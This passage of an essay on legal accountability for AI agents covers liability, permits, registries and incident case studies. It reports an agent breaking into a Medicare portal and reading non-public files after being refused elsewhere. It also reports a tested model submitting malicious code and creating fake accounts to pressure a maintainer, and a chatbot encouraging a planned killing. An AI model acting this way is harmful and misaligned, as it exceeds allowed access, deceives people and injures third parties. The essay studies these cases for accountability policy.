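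A simpler explanation is that "agent" suggests a product that will do your work for you, and companies want to sell such products. To show that companies chose the word to avoid liability, critics would need evidence such as internal emails in which a company considered liability when choosing it, or a series of court cases in which defendants relied on the word.

### Crimes without a criminal

Civil courts can usually find someone to pay damages, but criminal courts have a harder task because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Krook imagines an AI agent that hires people through an online labour platform for small jobs that together amount to a crime. The user asked only for something legal. Each worker knows about one innocent-looking errand, such as collecting a parcel. The developer has never heard of the user or the workers. The agent planned the crime, but it is not a legal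 person and can't have criminal intent, so there may be nobody to convict.

The website RentAHuman already lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. One agent advertised for someone to meet "my human David" at a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion that he planned to kill the Queen of England. It answered, "That's very wise." He later entered royal grounds with a crossbow. English courts have held that a few words of encouragement can be enough to make a person an accomplice, so a human friend who had written this might well have faced trial. The judge who sentenced Chail in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for what he did, but did not decide whether the chatbot was to blame and did not focus on the company that made it.

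Krook would fill the gap by changing what prosecutors have to prove. Users and hired workers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and anyone who deliberately got around an agent's safeguards would commit an offence of intent. Developers would be strictly liable for large-scale public harm. Strict liability seems harsh on workers. Someone who delivers a parcel for ten dollars has little chance of discovering what it is for, and is much easier to catch than the person who wrote the prompt. This rule could make the worker a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the whole scheme.

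None of these rules is much use if the police don't know who the user is, which is another of Krook's scenarios.

### Licences and names

One solution is to make someone formally accept responsibility for a machine before it operates. California does this with self-driving cars. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy them, and has to show that it can pay for accidents. The department can suspend the permit.

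In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said, among other things, that Cruise had at first not shown it the video of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The driver who first hit the woman had fled, but regulators could identify Cruise as the driverless car's operator because its name was on the permit.

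The permit identified the actor, named a forum, and gave that forum something to take away, three functions that are usually separate. Nobody had to work out whether the car was an agent, or which engineer had written the instruction to pull over. The system still had a gap for small offences. When police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo for an illegal U-turn in 2025, they couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, California law has let officers issue a notice to the manufacturer.

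Timaite and Castelle want regulators to license AI agents in a similar way. But self-driving cars are easier to license, because only a few companies can build them and the state owns the roads. Anyone can download a program such as OpenClaw and run an agent at home. If a regulator required permits, most applicants would be people who were already behaving well.

Lighter proposals would identify agents without licensing them. Kolt describes suggestions to give each agent an identifier and keep a record of what it does. Schiavi would require a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorised what the agent may do and who remains answerable even if it does something else. He insists on an individual, not "the team". That person must also be free to switch the agent off without being punished. Otherwise, companies could give the title to a junior employee and keep the decisions for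 themselves.

Blycha and colleagues propose a public registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company. They argue that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They are promoting their own system, and they acknowledge that one of its limits is that some people will stay outside it. Their best answer is that organisations could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. A bank or a large software project could do this now without any new law, and an operator who wanted access would have to name a person or company.

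All this would change very little for the booking agent, because everyone knew whose agent it was. A human-of-record might have helped if the finance department had been required to tell her about bank transfers, but then she would have been doing the work of Thompson's overseer, and her entry in the register would have been incidental.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, to look into public spending on medicine. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institution, then turned to a portal for Medicare statistics. There it made the server carry out its instructions,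 read public and non-public files, and created a small test file. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Investigators had found no sign that it had seen anyone's personal information.

The table combines the two accounts, using Australian dates.

| Date | Days after the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
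| 19 June | 0 | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | 84 | Staff notice the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | 88 | Services Australia confirms the weakness and informs the national cyber security centre |
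| 19 September | 92 | The Prime Minister's office finds out |
| 24 September | 97 | Albanese tells the public |

This case had no problem of many hands, at least between organisations. OpenAI had built the model, removed the safeguards, set the task and run the agent, so it couldn't blame an integrator or a customer. Yet the public waited 97 days for an explanation. For up to 54 of those days OpenAI apparently didn't know about the incident, which its staff found only when they went back over what Information Age reports as "billions" of runs. OpenAI then took another 29 days to write an email. A forum can't question anyone about an event it hasn't heard of, and only OpenAI, which had done the harm, could report this one.

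Albanese complained about the delay and the choice of inbox. He spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set up a task force, and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence that the police should investigate. By 29 September, the company had apologised and promised its own Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

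The government had to answer questions too. In November, the minister responsible for Services Australia released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. They show that OpenAI's email went unread for a day and a half, that it took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, and that staff worried that the company would announce the breach before the government was ready. Without Payman's request, the public would know much less about the government's delay than about OpenAI's.

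The legal consequences are still mostly plans. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and published them without the findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes. One recommendation is to "consider" making companies report AI safety incidents within a fixed time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty and sets no date. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), "significant penalties". It hopes to bring in legislation in 2027.

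Another recommendation is to draw up options for a "failure to prevent" offence. This could deal with the missing guilty mind, because prosecutors would not have to show that anybody intended the break-in. Britain already has such an offence for bribery. A company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. If a similar offence covered AI agents, the court would ask what OpenAI had done to keep an unsafeguarded model away from other people's servers. The company could answer with evidence, and the court would not have to decide what the agent wanted.

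OpenAI gave an account to a forum that could question it, and faced publicity and embarrassment over the breach. By Bovens's definition it was therefore accountable, though late and partly at its own convenience. A court may obtain a fuller account. On 16 November the State of California sued the company over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested very capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and made misleading public statements about safety. The case is undecided. If it continues, OpenAI will have to respond to a party that can demand documents, whereas in September it chose what to put in the email.

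Prime Minister Albanese's own media release used the phrase "a rogue AI agent", as if the machine had acted alone. OpenAI's email used the milder "an OpenAI model identified a way", which names the owner. Albanese had no wish to protect OpenAI, and he telephoned its chief executive despite his release's wording. In this case, talking about the AI as if it had acted alone doesn't seem to have shielded anyone from accountability.

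### Two attacks on software maintainers

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the model's safeguards against hacking. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

Both organisations published accounts in October, about three months later. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* describes how the institute replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* calls the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

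Two accounts are better than one because each organisation had a reason to examine the other's part. Anthropic had trained a model that behaved this way, and the institute had connected it to the internet without its safeguards. The replays also show why the model's own statements about right and wrong would have been a poor guide. But the harshest words in Anthropic's account are about the model. "Dishonesty" may accurately describe what the model did, but it doesn't fully explain it, because the people who can answer for it are those who trained the model and those who set up the test. The institute exists to examine other people's systems, so somebody else has to examine the institute when its own test goes wrong.

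In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent published an attack on matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh. He had a detailed public record of what the agent had done but did not know whom to ask about it. Undark reports that the person responsible eventually wrote to him anonymously and said the bot had acted on its own with little oversight.

Shambaugh couldn't check this explanation, ask a court to consider it or make its author take any responsibility. It is also a rather weak defence. A court that knew the operator's name might treat "little oversight" as an admission of carelessness, for the same reason that the operations manager can't defend himself by saying he had switched off the screen. Negligence, AB 316 and even defamation law would all be relevant to a case against the operator, but none of them can be used while the operator remains anonymous.
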